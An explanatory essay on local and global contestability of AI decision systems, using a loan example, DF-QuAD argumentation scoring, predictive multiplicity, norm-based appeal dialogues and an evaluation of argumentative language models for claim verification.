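# Local and global contestability of AI systems: contesting one decision and contesting the model behind it

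## Contesting a decision and contesting a model

Contestability is the ability to challenge what an AI system does and get it corrected. It matters most where software makes or shapes decisions about individuals, such as who gets credit, a welfare payment, medical cover or a job interview. The person the decision is about, called the decision subject, can complain that the system got this case wrong, or that it handles cases of this kind wrongly and will keep doing so until somebody changes it.

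Local contestability is the ability to challenge and correct the output, or the reasoning behind it, in one case. Global contestability is the ability to challenge and correct the model itself, so that later decisions in other cases change too. The model is the part of the system that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a refusal. In both cases, a contestation is a challenge made on stated grounds to get something corrected, so quietly working around a system one dislikes does not count.

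### Three rules for a loan

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model for granting loans to explain what a challenge can target. The model uses two facts about each applicant, whether they have a job and whether they have taken career breaks, and applies three rules.

- **Continuity rule:** an applicant who has a job and has taken no career breaks is continuously employed.
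- **Approval rule:** an applicant who is continuously employed gets a loan.
- **Refusal rule:** an applicant who is not continuously employed gets no loan.

Suppose a woman with a steady job asks for a loan, and her record shows a year of parental leave. The continuity rule does not cover her because she has taken a break. Nothing else in the model can establish that she is continuously employed, so the refusal rule applies. The same happens to a man whose employer sent him on a training course two decades ago, because the model stores career breaks as a yes or no, with no date, length or reason.

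Write M for the model, x for the application and y for the output, so that y = M(x). Leofante and colleagues distinguish three settings according to what the challenger disputes:

- **Setting A** is a challenge to the output y. The applicant says that the refusal is wrong, and need not refer to anything inside the model.
- **Setting B** is a challenge to how M got from x to y. The applicant objects to the continuity rule and the refusal rule as they apply to her: her leave should not have cost her the status of continuous employment, or the lack of that status should not have cost her the loan.
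- **Setting C** is a challenge to M as a whole, without reference to any input. Somebody might object to the approval rule, for instance on the ground that a steady job is too little to lend against when the model ignores the applicant's debts.

The challenger in setting C can be someone other than an applicant. Leofante and colleagues imagine a bank manager or a regulator who reads the continuity rule and suspects it is biased because it makes no allowance for career breaks.

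They set aside disputes about the input as trivial. If the bank had recorded a career break that never happened, a clerk could correct the record and run the application again without changing M. Such a dispute is hardly trivial for the applicant, but it marks one end of the scale because the correction affects nobody else.

### What a challenger needs

Setting A does not strictly require an explanation, since an applicant can dispute a refusal without knowing the reason for it. But an explanation makes her challenge stronger. If she learns that she was refused because of her career breaks, she can bring evidence that her employer encouraged her to take them for training.

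Setting B requires an explanation, and some common kinds are not enough. Feature-attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, score each input feature by its contribution to the output. Applied to the loan, such a method would show that career breaks counted heavily against the applicant, but not how. If the explanation instead sets out the continuity rule and the refusal rule for her case, she can see that the model does not count a parent who took leave as continuously employed, and that it refuses the application for this reason alone. She can then object that the reasoning is biased against people who take parental leave, which Leofante and colleagues consider a more powerful challenge than an objection to the feature alone. A local explanation, which covers a single input and its output, is enough for this.

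For setting C, the challenger needs a global explanation, one that covers all inputs and outputs. This is easy here because the model's three rules are readable and serve as the explanation. With a large neural network, somebody first has to produce a readable account of the model, and the challenge can only be as good as that account.

Contesting a decision or a model therefore depends heavily on whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the system actually reached its output. Suppose the bank attributes its decision to career breaks when the model relied on the applicant's postcode. She would put her effort into rebutting a reason that played no part, and the bank might then change a rule that was doing no harm. Leofante and colleagues also call for explanations to be robust. If two applicants with nearly identical records receive drastically different explanations,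 neither has much reason to base a challenge on theirs.

Explanation is one of four parts in their account of contestability. The challenger must also supply *grounds*, which are the reasons or evidence for the contestation. The two sides need some form of *interaction*, in ordinary language or through a formal protocol (the account allows for one AI system contesting another). A successful contestation must lead to *redress*, which is the correction of what was contested. Research on explainable AI has mostly stopped short of redress, although a bank can fully explain a refusal without changing anything.

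### Two meanings of "global"

In the loan example, a challenge to one decision leads to a change in the model. As redress, Leofante and colleagues suggest revising the continuity rule to allow exceptions for breaks due to training or parental leave. The applicant complained about her own refusal, but the revised rule would cover everyone who has taken parental leave.

Two papers that Dejl and Toni both worked on use "global" differently. Leofante and colleagues apply "local" and "global" to explanations, and contesting the whole model requires a global explanation, so the word refers to what the challenger disputes. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) use it to refer to the effect of a challenge. They call a method globally contestable when people can faithfully inspect the mechanism M by which it decides,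 and when a challenge to part of M, raised on one case x, can lead to a revised mechanism M′ that does better than M on other cases x′. The other cases must come from the same distribution as x (roughly, the same mix of cases), and "better" means better on a measure chosen beforehand.

Taken literally, the definition requires a challenge to start from a single case, so it excludes a regulator who reads the rulebook with no applicant in mind, even though setting C fits that regulator exactly. The challenge must also improve other decisions, so a new rule that gets one applicant her loan but makes the bank's other decisions worse would fail the test. Whether decisions have improved depends on who picks the measure. A bank that counts only repayments might find that a parental-leave exception improves its lending or harms it, but the complaint about unfairness to parents is the same either way.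 The definition requires other cases to come out right, but not case x itself.

The *target* of a contestation is what is in dispute, which may be one output, the reasoning behind it, or the whole model. Its *reach* is the set of cases that change if it succeeds, which may be only the contested case or others as well. Any combination of target and reach is possible.

| | **Reach: only the contested case** | **Reach: other cases as well** |
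|---|---|---|
| **Target: one output or its reasoning** | The applicant shows that her break was parental leave. A loan officer overrides the refusal and the three rules stay as they are. | The applicant makes the same complaint. The bank answers it by writing a parental-leave exception into the continuity rule, and the next parent who applies benefits too. |
| **Target: the whole model** | The applicant's lawyer argues that the continuity rule discriminates against parents in general. The bank grants this one loan to end the dispute and keeps the rule. | A regulator reads the continuity rule, finds it biased and orders the bank to replace it. Every later application goes through the new rule. |

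Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 real disputes and recorded separately what people contested and what came of it. They found that a dispute often begins with one concrete harm, such as an unfair decision, and then expands to the design of the system and the practices of the organisation behind it. Even then, the organisation may remedy individual cases without changing the system. In Arkansas, the state used an algorithm to allocate hours of home care under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, and nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut substantially. Faced with lawsuits, the state gave back pay and made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while it resisted audits and changes to the algorithm. It eventually abandoned the system after further litigation and public outcry.

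A correction can also reach other users before it helps the people who contested the system, and it may never help those people. Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots, restricted minors' access to its chats after media scrutiny and pressure from regulators, before any of the individual lawsuits over harm to teenagers had ended. The change reached many users before it did anything for the people who had sued. The table fits this case poorly because it defines wide reach as helping others as well as the person who contests.

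A challenge to a single decision can also have a wider effect because of the institution that hears it. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) reports an argument that when a judge rules on a municipal decision that rests heavily on a model's prediction, the ruling is implicitly about how the model operates too. The paper also reports that municipal legal staff telephone citizens who have lodged an appeal, look for alternative solutions and offer them the chance to withdraw. This may be kind to the citizen, but a withdrawn appeal produces no ruling that could help the next person.

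In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) reserve "contestability" for the decision subject who wants one past decision revoked. They treat whether an institution should be using the model at all as a question of "justification". One reason they give is that the two questions call for different information. A layperson can use facts about her own refusal, but judging a model's reliability across a population takes statistical and technical skill that nobody can reasonably expect of her. The burden of proof also differs, since the decision subject has to find the error in her own case, while developers and institutions have to show that the model works.

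This warning is fair, because a wide notion of contestability could shift the work of auditing a model onto the people with the fewest means to do it. But the narrow usage has no ready term for an applicant whose complaint about one refusal exposes a bad rule and gets it rewritten. An account of contestability needs to explain how a challenge to one decision can change many others. The wider vocabulary therefore seems worth keeping, as long as those who use it keep asking who bears the burden of proof.

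### Why oversight needs both

Australia's "robo-debt" scheme shows what happens when people can contest decisions but cannot effectively contest the system that makes them. For four years the government matched data on welfare payments against tax returns and automatically raised debts against recipients. The law required the government to prove a debt, but it sent letters pressing recipients to prove that they owed nothing. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recounts that recipients could take a debt notice to an administrative tribunal, which overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole system, yet the system kept running. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund the payments only after a class action. By then the scheme had put financial pressure on thousands of people, many of whom never contested their notice.

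In the table's terms, the tribunal heard arguments with wide implications but gave only local redress. The person who appealed got a full and immediate remedy, but the error stayed in place for everyone else. Local redress also favoured those with the time, knowledge and money to appeal. An appeals process can even help keep a faulty model in use. Lyons and colleagues cite a finding by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that governments have pointed to their appeals procedures to resist oversight and reform, arguing that ordinary appeals are enough to correct any errors.

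Individuals are badly placed to find some faults. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, which had proposed that people be able to challenge the use or output of an algorithm. Many respondents wanted people to be able to challenge the system's design as well, including its features, training data and decision rules, and its effects on whole groups. Some of them conceded that one person would struggle to mount such a challenge. A parent whose application is refused by a bank, for example, cannot tell from her own letter that the bank also refused most other parents. This difficulty led to calls in the submissions for class actions, audits and independent oversight. European data protection law provides a right to contest "the decision".

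Global redress stops the repetition, but it has drawbacks. It tends to be slow, and the applicant may need her loan this month. It also changes decisions for people who did not complain and had no say. The parental-leave exception only adds approvals, but even these may harm other applicants if the bank has a fixed sum to lend. The critic, by contrast, said that a steady job was too little to lend against. If the critic wins and the bank adds a test of existing debts, some people who would have been approved under the old rule will be refused because of a dispute they never heard of.

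One wrong decision is also rather weak evidence about a model. Huang and Grote point out that if an applicant would have succeeded had she belonged to another group, she has grounds to demand a review, but this does not directly show that the model discriminates against her group as a whole. A model can also perform equally well across groups and still discriminate against an individual. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. A similar distinction makes sense for models. A single good complaint can be reason enough to examine a rule, but anyone rewriting the rule should first test the new version on other people's cases.

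### Arguments with numbers

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents reasoning as arguments that attack or support one another and computes which prevail. Leofante and colleagues think it suits all four parts of contestability. A graph of arguments can serve as an explanation, the challenger's grounds can be added to it as further arguments, the interaction can be a debate, and redress can mean revising the graph. In 2024 they supported this view with separate lines of research, each covering one part or another, and acknowledged that joining these into complete systems would take considerable engineering.

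The most relevant kind of graph here is the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), called "bipolar" because it has both attacks and supports. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) define a QBAF as a set of arguments, an attack relation and a support relation between them, and a function that gives every argument a base score from 0 to 1. The base score is the argument's weight before attacks and supports are counted. No argument may both attack and support the same argument. They also require the graph to be a tree, with the disputed claim at its root.

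A gradual semantics is a fixed rule that uses base scores, attacks and supports to calculate each argument's final score, called its strength, which also ranges from 0 to 1. Many of the systems in this field use one called DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"). Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* to compare options in design and policy debates, because the earlier method could produce discontinuities, or sudden jumps in the result.

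DF-QuAD works in two steps. It begins by pooling the strengths of an argument's attackers into one number, a, and those of its supporters into another, s. If the attackers have strengths v₁ to vₙ, then

a = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

and a is 0 if there are no attackers. The formula for s is the same, with supporters in place of attackers. The second step compares the two pooled numbers and adjusts the base score b:

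- if a = s, strength = b
- if a > s, strength = b − b × (a − s)
- if s > a, strength = b + (1 − b) × (s − a)

The score moves from b towards 0 when the attackers are stronger, and towards 1 when the supporters are stronger. The difference in strength determines what fraction of the available distance the score moves. An argument that nothing attacks or supports keeps its base score, so one can calculate the scores from the outer ends of the tree inwards to the claim.

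For example, the claim "the bank should grant this loan" might have a base score of 0.5, with a supporting argument, "she has a steady job", at 0.6 and an attacking argument, "she has taken a career break", at 0.8. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the strength of the claim is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. Freedman and colleagues accept a claim only when its strength is above 0.5, so by their threshold the bank refuses the loan. They chose that threshold because it suited their task, and did not tune it.

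Now the applicant contests the weight of the attacking argument. She says a career break is much less informative to a lender than 0.8 implies, and the bank agrees to lower the weight to 0.5. The support now exceeds the attack by 0.1, so the claim gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and the verdict flips, as it would have for any weight below 0.6.

She could also leave the 0.8 unchanged and add the argument "the break was parental leave". It has a base score of 0.5 and attacks the career-break argument, which drops to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The claim then rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.60, and she again gets the loan. Unlike lowering the 0.8, adding the argument records her grounds in the graph, where anyone who reviews the decision later can read them.

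Pooling affects which arguments are worth contesting. If the original graph had another attacker, "her credit history is short", at 0.5, the pooled attack would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the claim would fall to 0.35. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, point out that if one attacker has strength 1, the pooled attack is 1 whatever the strength of the others. A challenger who faces such an argument can be right about all the others and still not change the claim's strength. The paper also shows that with a base score of 0.5, the second step simplifies to 0.5 + 0.5 × (s − a), which makes examples like these easy to check by hand.

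The calculation is deterministic, so both sides can work out the effect of a proposed correction before anyone makes it. But whether a career break should get 0.8 or 0.5 has to be decided on the grounds, because the formula doesn't determine it.

The formula also does not determine how many applicants the correction affects. If the bank's system builds a new graph for every application, lowering the career-break argument changes one verdict. If it stores a single graph and fits it to each applicant, as the ArgEval system of Dejl and colleagues does with medical treatments, the same edit changes the calculation for every later applicant who has taken a career break.

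## Challenging one decision without seeing inside the model

An applicant can dispute the weight of an argument about career breaks only if the bank's system uses arguments. Often the system is a statistical model that returns a score, and the applicant sees only a refusal and perhaps a short reason. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a refusal that cites insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. An applicant given these reasons knows why the bank refused her but has no way to show that the refusal was a mistake.

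Computer scientists have worked much more on *recourse* than on contestation. Recourse is advice about what to change to get a different answer, such as paying off another loan before applying again. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats contestation as the counterpart of recourse. An applicant who follows recourse advice accepts that the bank was right to think she would not have repaid. She changes her circumstances so that she gets the loan and also repays it. An applicant who contests the decision holds that she would have repaid all along, so the decision has to change. Advice that helps the first applicant can be useless to the second. For example, telling her to pay off her debts doesn't help if the unpaid debt in her file is a stranger's.

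They consider only reversing a single decision (setting A in the loan example) and ask what evidence would oblige the bank to reverse it.

### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

The bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. Write y = 1 if she would repay and y = 0 if she would not (here y is a fact about her, not the model's output). Her features x are things the bank can measure, such as her salary and debts, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays. The bank also chooses a threshold τ, which the probability of repayment has to exceed. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, there are three decisions to compare:

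- The **normatively correct** decision is d* = y.
- The **epistemically correct** decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise.
- The **actual** decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise, where p̂ is the model's estimate of p and x̃ is the bank's record of her features.

If τ = 0.5 and 30% of people with her features repay, and she is one of them, refusing her is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. A better model of the same features would still have refused her. If instead 70% of such people repay and the model estimates 45%, the refusal is epistemically incorrect, even if she would have defaulted.

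Both standards are the bank's own. "Normative" refers to the bank's aim of lending to people who will repay, whether or not that aim is fair. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this basis because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank has reason to give way when someone shows that it has departed from its own principles. But if people who took parental leave do repay less often, refusing them may be epistemically correct, and the scheme has no place for a complaint that the refusal is discriminatory. The paper leaves such complaints to research on fairness.

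It distinguishes four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay. | Evidence the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from what her features warrant. | Wrong feature values, or disagreement among equally good models |
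| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for some possible applicant close to her. | A counterfactual or an anchor that clashes with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some possible applicant close to her. | A LIME explanation that clashes with a sound intuition |

If the bank's record of her is accurate, a wrong decision about her means that there is a wrong decision among the cases close to hers, her own included, and a wrong decision always involves a wrong estimate. However, a wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, and an error in a case close to hers doesn't show that the bank decided hers wrongly. The paper's case against relying on explanations depends on these two gaps.

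### What an explanation can prove

Selbst and Barocas proposed in 2018 that people could find grounds for a challenge by comparing an explanation with their intuitions. For example, a loan applicant can reasonably suspect that something is wrong with the model if the explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. Freiesleben and colleagues test three pairings of an explanation with an intuition, assuming each time that the intuition is true.

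A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the applicant's features that would have flipped the decision. Such an explanation can conflict with the intuition that nearly identical people should get the same decision. The paper uses a toy model to show how little follows from this conflict. The model has a single feature, x, between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it rises and then wrongly falls. The decision threshold is 0.5, and "close" means within 0.1. The table shows four cases.

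| x (true probability) | Model's estimate | Actual decision | Epistemically correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | approve | refuse |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | approve | approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | refuse | approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that the bank would have approved her at 0.26. She is right that the two cases deserve the same decision, but the mistake is the approval at 0.26, and her refusal is correct. The applicant at 0.80 learns that the bank would have approved her at 0.74. Her score and the gap are the same as the first applicant's, yet her refusal is wrong. Neither applicant can tell from the counterfactual whether her refusal is correct.

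The paper also gives an example from real data, using a decision tree trained on the German Credit dataset, which records 1,000 borrowers as good or bad risks. Among the applicants the tree refused, the one with the closest counterfactual had asked for 1,344 and would have got the loan by asking for 1,382. If a larger loan is harder to repay, either the refusal at 1,344 is wrong or the approval at 1,382 would be. This inconsistency seems enough to demand a review, which Huang and Grote distinguish from overturning a decision, but it does not show which answer is wrong.

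The tree is also a poor model, and the paper presents it as an example of overfitting. It is right about 68% of the time, while approving everybody would be right 70% of the time. It refuses 26.4% of the good borrowers. These figures imply that about 37 of its 70 refusals in the test set of 200 went to good risks. A refused applicant who knew that more than half of those refused were good risks would have a better argument than the counterfactual gives her.

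A LIME explanation proves even less. LIME fits a straight line to the model's estimates around one person, and the slope shows whether a feature raised or lowered the score there. For the person who asked for 1,344, the requested amount had a positive weight of 0.0614, which clashes with the intuition that asking for more should not help. In the toy model, LIME gives a slope of −2 for an applicant at 0.60, although a higher x should help. Her estimate is wrong (0.80 instead of 0.60), but the model is right to approve her and decides correctly for everyone within 0.1 of her. LIME gives the same slope for the refused applicant at 0.80.

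An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes among cases similar to the applicant's, for example "if the repayment period is long and the checking account is of this type, refuse". It can clash with a belief that certain facts are sufficient reason to approve. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this clash, too, shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. Their counterexample is weak, however, because the rule it relies on covers only people below 0.5, and the person in it is at 0.55. If a true rule did cover her and the model decided against it, the decision would be epistemically wrong by definition. But she wouldn't need the anchor to prove this, because the rule and the bank's refusal would be enough. Such a rule is hard to find because it must hold without exception. Even a very high salary isn't a sufficient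 reason to lend if the applicant also has very high debts.

### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Training a model involves choices that the data do not determine, such as the type of model, its settings and the random seed. Different choices would have given the bank other models that perform about as well overall but disagree about individuals, which is known as *predictive multiplicity*. The paper argues that unless the bank has a good reason to think its own model is superior, it has no good reason to prefer that model's decision about this applicant.

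Suppose there are 100 such models, of which 60 refuse her and 40 approve her. If refusal is epistemically correct, 40 models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 60 are. A model picked at random therefore had at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares, provided that her recorded features are accurate.

This number measures how much her result depended on which model the bank happened to use. It can never exceed 50%, so on its own it cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It also ignores whether the bank's model is in the majority or the minority. If 95 of the 100 models approve her and the bank happens to use one of the five that refuse, the bound falls to 5%, even though she seems to have a much better complaint than before. To argue that the 95 are probably right, she would have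 to add that they do not all share one mistake.

Models can disagree about a loan applicant for different reasons. They may all score her near the threshold, between 0.48 and 0.52, because people with her features are about equally likely to repay or default. Or the scores may run from 0.2 to 0.9 because the bank has learned little about people like her. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell applicants how much the models disagree in their case, measured on a random sample of models drawn without regard to the applicant's features.

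Errors in the record are a more familiar kind of evidence. Her file may include a court judgment against another woman of the same name. Suppose the model scores her at 0.44 with the judgment and 0.63 without it, and the threshold is 0.5. To show that the error mattered, she needs to see the record and to have what the paper calls *what-if access*, the ability to get the model's score for a limited number of other inputs. The bank can hardly reply that its model may be wrong about the corrected record, because it relies on the same model for everyone else.

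Leofante and colleagues set disputes about inputs aside as trivial, but here such disputes rank as high as disagreement between models. Correcting an input is trivial once somebody has found the error, but an applicant typically knows only the data she entered herself. The argument also assumes that the model is sound. In the toy model, correcting a recorded 0.20 to the true 0.30 raises the score from 0.40 to 0.60, so the applicant gets a loan that a 30% chance of repayment does not warrant.

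The third possibility is to present evidence that the model has no input for. If software flags a student for cheating, the student can produce early drafts and a version history. The same applies to loans. If 100 applicants have identical features and 40 of them would repay, a bank that requires a repayment probability of at least 0.5 refuses them all. That decision is correct given what the bank knows, but wrong for the 40 who would repay. Suppose 20 of the applicants then show signed contracts for better jobs, and 16 of those 20 would repay (80%), compared with 24 of the other 80 (30%). A bank that considers the contracts approves the 20. It makes 4 bad loans and refuses 24 people who would have repaid, for a total of 28 errors instead of 40.

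The paper calls this *overruling evidence* and defends it with the principle of total evidence, the philosophical rule that beliefs should rest on everything one knows. It also offers a proof that a bank with perfect probability estimates never makes more wrong decisions, on average, by taking extra evidence into account. The proof holds only when the bank's approval threshold is a 0.5 chance of repayment. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and 75 of 100 applicants would repay. The bank approves everyone and makes 25 errors. If new evidence then divides the applicants into 50 with a 90% chance of repaying and 50 with a 60% chance, the bank refuses the second 50. It now makes 35 errors, with 5 bad loans and 30 refusals of people who would have repaid. But a bank with a threshold of 0.7 presumably minds a bad loan more than a lost customer. If errors are weighted by what they cost the bank, the new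 evidence still leaves it better off, and the principle holds.

In practice the bank rarely knows how much a job contract changes the odds of repayment, so the applicant has to argue the point and the two sides negotiate. For some wrong refusals, there is also no evidence. For example, an applicant who would have repaid only because she later won the lottery cannot show this when she applies.

All of this costs the bank money, because it would have to train several models that each meet its standards of fairness, answer queries that might reveal trade secrets, and read what applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that a right to contest means little without such evidence, and that an institution unable to support contestation should perhaps not automate the decision. They also think European data protection law arguably already grants access to the evidence. Their scheme works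 best when both sides want the right answer. They leave open who should supply the evidence, and who should mediate, when the bank does not want to find out whether its decision was wrong.

### When one reversal unsettles many decisions

Removing a stranger's court judgment from an applicant's file changes only that file. Submitting a job contract helps only that applicant, unless the bank starts asking everyone for one. A challenge based on disagreement between models can't be limited to one applicant, because the same models also disagree about other people.

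If 100 equally good models assess 1,000 applicants, they might all approve 500, all refuse another 300, and disagree about the remaining 200. Suppose the bank's own model refuses 90 of those 200 and approves 110. If the bank reverses one of the 90 refusals merely because other models disagreed, the other 89 applicants can demand the same. If it reverses them all, it will refuse only the 300 applicants whom every model refuses. Its lending rule will then be more generous than before, although nobody contested the model. The 110 applicants have no reason to complain, but their approvals are no better supported than the 90 refusals were.

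The bank could act only when, say, a third of the models disagree with its own. It could also follow the majority of models, or pass all 200 cases to a loan officer. Each policy still changes how the bank treats a whole region of applicants, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. A challenge to a single output can therefore have a wide reach, because its grounds apply to many other people.

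### Judging a decision against norms

The evidence so far concerns how well the bank predicts. The woman who took parental leave might accept the prediction and still say the bank should not hold her leave against her. To assess that complaint, someone has to compare the decision with a norm, which they can do without seeing inside the model.

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer's *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021) presents Algocate, an interactive tool for this purpose that generates evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms. Freiesleben and colleagues find the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because somebody must first write a complete logical specification of the norms and rank the arguments by strength. In the loan example, one norm might forbid the bank from counting parental leave against an applicant, and another might forbid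 it from lending to anyone whose income fell sharply last year. A parent just back from leave falls under both, so somebody must decide in advance which norm prevails. Banks also tend to use learned models where they cannot write down good rules for every case, so a complete set of norms may be least available in the cases where applicants most need one.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial reply, though it does not discuss Algocate. It too treats the system as a black box, and it includes the organisation that uses the system in the box. It argues that the organisation owes the applicant a justification. If a bank tells a loan applicant that it took her age into account, it has explained the refusal without justifying it, and under anti-discrimination law the explanation may even count against the bank. A justification would have to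 connect the decision to a policy, such as a requirement that borrowers be of legal age and finish repaying before they retire.

The bank's representative and the applicant take turns making arguments, each with a premise and a conclusion. The representative may begin by asserting, without a reason, that the bank should reject the loan. Dignum and colleagues call this a supposition, and the applicant can dispute it by asserting the opposite, which amounts to asking why. The representative must then give a reason. In one of their examples, the bank says that the applicant cannot have a youth loan because she is over 18, and she answers that she can, because she is under 25 and unemployed. Her argument wins if the loan conditions contain that exception. The bank can still attack her premise by saying that her identity card gives her age as 26, and she can reply that the system misread the card.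 Whoever runs out of sufficiently strong arguments loses the appeal.

This exchange can begin without a complete set of norms, because a claim needs support only when the other side disputes it. The ranking of arguments can also stay incomplete. Suppositions are generally the weakest arguments and those based on perceived facts the strongest, and the parties may dispute the order of the rest. This removes much of the work that Algocate requires in advance but leaves some of it for the appeal, where participants still need a way to decide between norms that conflict. Dignum and colleagues also concede that an automated arbitrator would need a strict list of admissible kinds of argument and evidence, though they would let people contest the list. They mention a prototype arbitrator but report no experiment, so it is unknown how often such dialogues would reach a sensible end.

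A rejected applicant can argue that the bank approved someone with the same properties. For Freiesleben and colleagues, a clash between two similar cases shows only that one of the decisions is wrong, and it might be the other person's approval. In a dialogue about norms, the same fact can support a stronger challenge. If the bank has committed itself to treating like cases alike, its inconsistency already breaches that commitment, and the applicant does not have to prove that she would have repaid.

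An appeal in this scheme can challenge the input, the output or the algorithm. Dignum and colleagues associate appeals by individuals with local changes to the algorithm, and audits by third parties with global ones. They would also attach obligations to each possible outcome of a dialogue. If an applicant wins because the bank misread her identity card, the bank might be obliged to correct her file. If she wins because the bank's policy breaches a norm, it might be obliged to change the policy for everyone. They leave open, for future work, which obligations should follow from which arguments.

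## Argumentative language models: correcting one verdict

In an argumentative large language model (ArgLLM), a language model writes reasons for and against a claim and scores them, and a fixed formula computes the verdict from the scores. Anyone who disputes the verdict can change a score or add an argument, and the formula gives a new result. The arguments come before the verdict, whereas in the appeals that Dignum and colleagues describe, the bank argues for a decision that its system has already made, perhaps for other reasons.

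Freedman and colleagues designed ArgLLMs partly in response to a weakness of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. The model generates both the steps and the answer as text, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the steps. Freedman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others, which found that such reasoning can misrepresent why a model answered as it did. Refuting a step may therefore leave the answer unchanged. A user can also tell the model that it is wrong, but its reply is partly random, so even a good objection may not change the answer.

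### From a claim to a verdict

An ArgLLM takes a factual claim and labels it True or False in three steps:

1. A language model writes one argument that supports the claim and one that attacks it. At depth 2, it also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
2. A second prompt asks the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument makes a compelling case. These percentages become the base scores.
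3. DF-QuAD combines the scores into a strength for the claim. The label is True if the strength is above 0.5, and False otherwise.

The claim is the root of the tree and needs a base score too. Freedman and colleagues tried a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments determine the verdict, and they also tried the model's stated confidence in the claim.

The paper's first example uses the language model Mixtral and the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain". The supporting argument, that Kepler's works were once controversial, got 0.85. The attacking argument, that precise historical records are lacking, got 0.70. The paper reports a final strength of 0.75, so the label is True.

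The support exceeds the attack by 0.15, so a neutral root score of 0.5 would give 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. To get 0.75, the root score b must satisfy b + (1 − b) × 0.15 = 0.75, so b is about 0.71. Mixtral had apparently rated the claim at 71% without the two arguments, which added only four points, so the label would have been True without them. Yet Mixtral answered False when asked directly whether the claim was true, both with and without chain-of-thought.

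An ArgLLM's explanation is faithful in a limited sense. The verdict follows from the scores by arithmetic that anyone can repeat, so the graph always accurately shows how the arguments led to the verdict. But the scores come from the language model, and the graph doesn't show why the supporter got 0.85 or the claim 0.71.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires implicit reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They compared ArgLLMs with three baselines: asking the model whether the claim is true, asking for its confidence and answering True if it was above 50%, and chain-of-thought. The table gives some of the accuracies, with ArgLLMs at depth 1.

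| Claims and model | Direct question | Chain-of-thought | Confidence only | ArgLLM, neutral root | ArgLLM, estimated root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, Mixtral | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| MedClaim, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
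| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The full results cover 22 pairings of a model with a dataset. With a neutral root, ArgLLMs at depth 1 were less accurate than direct questioning in 21 of them. With an estimated root, they were more accurate in 8 pairings, less accurate in 10 and equally accurate in 4. They did worst on the medical claims.

The "confidence only" column shows that the arguments contributed little. That baseline uses almost the same question that supplies the estimated root, so the two columns differ mainly in whether the arguments count. Adding the arguments raised accuracy in 10 pairings, lowered it in 6 and left it unchanged in 6, never changing it by more than 0.04. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the model's own rating of the claim, which the arguments do not explain. With a neutral root, the verdict depends entirely on the arguments, but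 it is wrong more often. The test may slightly understate the accuracy possible with a neutral root, because Freedman and colleagues used the pair of prompts that did best with an estimated root. In their pilot, that pair averaged 0.613 with a neutral root, while another pair reached 0.638.

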